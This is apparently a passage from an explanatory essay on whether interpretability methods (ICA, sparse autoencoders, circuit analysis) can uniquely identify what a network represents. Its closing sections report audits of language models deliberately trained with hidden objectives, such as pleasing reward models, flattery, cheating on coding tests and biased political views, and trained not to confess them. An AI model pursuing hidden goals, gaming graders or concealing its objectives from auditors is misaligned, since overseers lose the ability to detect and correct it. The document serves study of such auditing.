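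Mathematicians have proved that order and signs are the only ambiguities in a tanh network under certain conditions, including that it has no spare neurons. Adding one neuron to each layer of a minimal tanh network joins the separate sets of weights that compute the same function into a single connected set, much as an agent with only one goal creates a continuous ambiguity in the two-goal model. ReLU networks can have further ambiguities, and the rank of the Jacobian can differ even between sets of weights that compute the same function.

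Zhao and colleagues also describe weight changes that preserve a network's output only on a particular dataset. This ambiguity matters because two networks related in this way pass the same tests on that dataset but can behave differently on other data.

### Recovering hidden factors

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so researchers usually look for meaningful *directions* in a layer's activity, meaning weighted combinations of its neurons. The simplest model treats the activity x as a mixture of hidden factors s:

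x = A s

The researcher sees many examples of x and wants to recover the matrix A and the factors. *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023) reviews when this is possible.

*Factor analysis* assumes that the factors are independent and Gaussian. If two factors, s₁ and s₂, each have a variance of 1, their joint probability depends only on s₁² + s₂², the squared distance from the centre. Rotating the factors doesn't change this distance, so we can't tell from the data which rotation is correct, as with the economic shocks.

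*Independent component analysis* (ICA) assumes that the factors are independent but not Gaussian, which removes the rotation. To see how, suppose that s₁ is 1 if a model's answer is correct and −1 if it isn't, and that s₂ is 1 if the grader will approve and −1 if not. All four combinations are equally common. The layer has two neurons, with activity x₁ = (s₁ + s₂)/√2 and x₂ = (s₁ − s₂)/√2:

| Correct | Grader approves | x₁ | x₂ |
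|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 1.41 | 0 |
| Yes | No | 0 | 1.41 |
| No | Yes | 0 | −1.41 |
| No | No | −1.41 | 0 |

The neurons x₁ and x₂ both have a variance of 1 and are uncorrelated, but they aren't independent, because whenever one is nonzero the other is zero. A researcher who used only variances and correlations, which are all that Gaussian data provide, would miss this dependence and might conclude that x₁ and x₂ were the factors.

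ICA can use this to find the true factors. Consider the combination u = s₁ cos θ + s₂ sin θ, which always has a variance of 1. The average of u⁴ is

1 + sin²(2θ)

This is 1 for the true factors and 2 for x₁ and x₂. Gaussian factors would give 3 at every angle, so the true factors are the combinations furthest from Gaussian. Hyvärinen and colleagues explain that this works because sums of independent variables tend to be more Gaussian than the variables themselves.

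A short proof shows that the method isn't limited to this example. Suppose that rotating two independent factors by θ gives two new variables that are also independent. The logarithm of their joint probability density is then a sum of two separate terms, so its mixed second derivative is zero. If g₁ and g₂ are the log-densities of the original factors, this means

cos θ sin θ (g₁″(s₁) − g₂″(s₂)) = 0

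for all values of s₁ and s₂. Either θ is a multiple of 90°, which only swaps the factors or flips their signs, or g₁″ and g₂″ equal the same constant, which is true only of Gaussians. With more factors, one of them can be Gaussian, but *Towards Interpretable Deep Generative Models via Causal Representation Learning* (2025) notes that two are enough to break identification.

ICA therefore recovers the factors up to their order, sign and scale. If we fix the scale by giving each factor a variance of 1, the two-factor example has eight solutions, from two orders and four combinations of signs. The data don't show which factor is "correct" and which is "approved", or which sign means yes.

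The result depends heavily on independence. If the grader is accurate, correctness and approval will usually go together. Suppose they agree 90% of the time. After rescaling to a variance of 1, the least Gaussian combination is now the difference s₁ − s₂, whose average fourth power is 10. A researcher who extracted it first would be left with the sum as the other factor, and would have found neither correctness nor approval. Goals that are hard to distinguish by observing behaviour tend to be correlated in this way, because training rarely separated them.

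The mixing also has to be linear. If x can be any smooth, invertible function of the factors, many sets of independent factors always fit, as Darmois showed in 1952. Hyvärinen and colleagues describe ways to identify the factors in this case by using extra information, such as how the factors change over time.

### Sparse autoencoders

A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a small network that rewrites a layer's activity as a sum of a few directions chosen from a long list. Each direction is called a *feature*. Researchers hope individual features will correspond to concepts such as "French text" or "flattery".

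Results from independent component analysis (ICA) give some reason to think the data might determine the direction of a feature that is usually zero and occasionally large, because such a feature is far from Gaussian. Training a sparse autoencoder (SAE) also removes the scale ambiguity by giving every direction a length of 1. But an SAE usually has many more features than the layer has dimensions, and its features needn't be independent, so the standard ICA guarantees may not apply.

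Having too many features can create ambiguity even if we know all their directions. Suppose three features point at 0°, 60° and 120° in a plane. An activity pointing at 30° is a positive mixture of the features at 0° and 60°, but also of those at 0° and 120°. Both mixtures use two features, so we can't choose between them by preferring the sparser explanation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that classical theory guarantees a unique answer only if the directions are close enough to perpendicular, which is unlikely in large language models.

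The simplest check is to train an SAE again from a different random starting point. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) paired up the features from two runs and counted a pair as shared if both the directions that detect the feature and the directions that rebuild the activity matched closely. The runs shared only 30% of their features for the language model Llama 3 8B and 42% for the much smaller Pythia 160M. Across nine SAEs trained on Pythia, about 35% of the features in a typical run appeared in none of the others.

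Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 and used a looser definition of a match. About 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, while about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. More training reduced the share of unstable features, but it levelled off at around 8%.

Gerasimov and colleagues also found that, although the directions of individual unstable features changed from run to run, together they covered much the same region of the layer's activity. To see how this could happen, they built artificial data from 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 almost every time, but a feature in the plane had only about a 25% chance of reappearing. The runs found the same plane but picked out different directions within it. So the plane can be identified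 even if the directions within it can't, as with rotated Gaussian factors. They caution that this may not explain every unstable feature in real models.

The results also depend on how researchers train the SAE. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on small amounts of data with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens (words or pieces of words). An SAE for Gemma-2-2B trained on 5 million tokens reconstructed the model's activity almost as well as the reference, but only 2% of its features matched the reference's features. With 50 million tokens, 29% matched. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that about 64% of features were stable when the SAE could use 64 at a time, 56% when it could use 128, and almost none when it could use 256.

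Runs can find different features even when the data determine them, because training can get stuck at different imperfect solutions. Paulo and Belrose explain their results this way. If the runs agree, they may still have found features the model doesn't use, since they all share the same design and may share its biases. Ghosh and colleagues prove that runs with different amounts of data will eventually agree, but they have to assume that the best solutions differ only in the order of the features.

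Barez and colleagues recommend describing SAE features as one valid approximate decomposition rather than the true one. They also mention attempts to fine-tune a language model so that its activity fits a set of nearly perpendicular features. Such fine-tuning makes the features easier to identify, but they are features of the fine-tuned model, which may not have the same goals as the original.

### Many explanations of one network

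Some researchers want to find the algorithm a network uses, not just its features. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether the usual tests allow only one explanation of that algorithm. They used networks small enough to search exhaustively, starting with one that computed XOR using two hidden layers of three neurons.

The first of their two searches began with *circuits*, subsets of a network's neurons and connections. They removed everything outside each circuit and checked whether the circuit still computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to interpret its neurons as logic gates, such as "and" and "or", that were consistent with the neurons' activity.

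The other search started with an algorithm, a particular arrangement of gates, and looked for groups of neurons that could represent each gate. A group passed only if replacing its activity with activity from another input changed the output exactly as the algorithm predicted.

| What they counted | Number that passed |
|---|---|
| Circuits that compute XOR on their own | 85 |
| Average number of interpretations per circuit | 536 |
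| Total interpretations of circuits | 45,543 |
| Algorithms that fit, out of two tested | 2 |
| Ways of locating those algorithms in the network | 159 |

These aren't just differences in naming, because Méloux and colleagues didn't count interpretations that only swapped the labels 0 and 1.

Two algorithms could both pass the intervention test because, in a trained network, the researcher has to decide which neurons represent each gate and which levels of activity count as "on". Different choices can make different algorithms fit. An intervention easily separated the two XOR networks at the start of this section because we already knew what each unit stood for.

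As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network to compute several functions at once reduced the number, but adding functions beyond about four did not reduce it further.

One response is to make the tests stricter. A circuit can compute XOR after we delete the rest of the network even if the intact network doesn't rely on it. Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring an explanation to account for all the network's states and to justify leaving any part out. Preferring the smallest circuit didn't single out one explanation in their experiments.

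Another response is that results from tiny networks may not apply to large models. Méloux and colleagues accept this, but think that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models should explain why. They also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. If the earlier layers contain any valid circuit, the whole network has at least that many.

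A third view is that explanations can be useful without being unique. Physicists have two formulations of classical mechanics that describe the world differently but make the same predictions, and they use whichever is more convenient. This argument is good when the explanations agree on the question being asked. All 45,543 interpretations describe a network whose output we can calculate for any input, but they can imply different effects from editing a particular neuron. With a large model, interpretations could also differ on how it would respond to inputs nobody has tried, and evaluators usually want an explanation so that they can predict those responses.

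### Audits of planted objectives

Researchers can test whether internal evidence helps in practice by training a model to have a hidden objective and asking auditors to find it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four human teams succeeded in a 2025 experiment by Samuel Marks and colleagues. The model's objective was to please the reward models that score answers during training. The teams used several techniques, including inspecting SAE features.

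Human teams can't repeat an audit once they know the answer, so Sheshadri and colleagues replaced them with an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, covering 14 hidden behaviours such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests. Half of the models learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from documents that described it. The researchers then trained all of them not to confess. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses per investigation. An investigation succeeded if any guess was right.

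| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Having the model continue many pieces of plain text | 58.0% |
| Having the model write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| Writing the start of the model's replies | 51.6% |
| Shifting the model's activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three most successful tools used another AI model to generate a wide range of prompts. Without these prompts, the same techniques did no better than ordinary chat. The best evidence therefore came from text the models being tested produced in unusual situations, not from their internals.

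Internal tools raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confessing. On models with the stronger training, the tools made the agent slightly less successful. Sparse autoencoders provided little benefit overall.

The agent identified one model's scepticism of AI regulation in only one of 16 runs with chat alone, but in eight with an SAE. The SAE showed features related to AI governance, which led the agent to ask the model about AI policy until its answers made the bias clear. Two of the prompting tools did better, with 15 successes each. In another case, an SAE showed features about programming contests in a model that cheated on coding tests, but the agent never worked out what they meant.

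How researchers plant a behaviour also affects how easy it is to find. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained 61 small models to have one of three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food. They used seven training methods, adjusted so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. Tools that examine a model's internals still detected the quirk much more easily in some models than in others. It was often harder to find when the researchers had mixed it into normal training instead of adding it afterwards. Failing to find an objective is therefore weak evidence that there isn't one, especially in a model that acquired its goals during ordinary training.

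Other studies raise similar doubts about what audits measure. *How to train your model organism* (2026) planted biases in models that answer medical questions, and found that audits without internal tools succeeded more often when the model tended to mention its bias (a correlation of 0.79). *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) checked 13 AuditBench models and found that only seven clearly showed the behaviour they were supposed to have. Its own fine-tuning method worked on all seven. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) notes that we don't know whether tools that help find planted behaviours will also help find ones that arise naturally.

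### A name, a direction or a goal

An auditor can succeed in AuditBench by describing a model's behaviour without identifying the goal behind it. If a model criticises AI regulation, its goal might be to prevent regulation or to please users who dislike it, or it might have picked up the habit from its training documents. To decide between these explanations, an auditor might look for a feature that represents the objective. For example, they might find a feature that is active when a model flatters its grader and label it "wants the grader's approval".

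The label is the weakest part of this finding. Researchers often have a language model write such labels from examples of text that activate the feature. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on an untrained copy of GPT-2 with random weights. Few of the features reappeared in other runs, but their labels could still score well on standard tests. Paulo and Belrose also found convincing labels for features that were missing from other runs.

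The evidence for the direction is stronger if changing it changes the model's behaviour. Barez and colleagues recommend checking whether removing the feature removes the behaviour, whether activating it alone produces the behaviour, and whether it affects anything else. Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Xeno-Interpretability*, point out that a direction can pass such tests even if people have no adequate concept for what it represents. An auditor could then report where the direction is and what it does without naming it.

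But a feature that controls flattery might not represent a goal. It could represent a habit of using complimentary language, or a belief that a grader is present. As with the rat and the moved water, the auditor can test whether the behaviour changes appropriately with new information. They could activate the feature in some conversations where the grader prefers short answers and others where it prefers long ones. If the feature represents a desire for approval, the model should match the grader's preferred length. If it represents a habit of flattery, the model should produce compliments in both cases.

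To rule out that the feature represents the belief that a grader is present, the auditor could tell the model in every conversation that a grader will score its answer. Activating a feature for that belief should then make little difference, whereas activating one for the desire should still make the model try harder to match the grader's preferences. Even a feature that passed both tests wouldn't show whether the model wants approval for its own sake or to avoid retraining, which Højmark and colleagues' behavioural tests didn't determine either.
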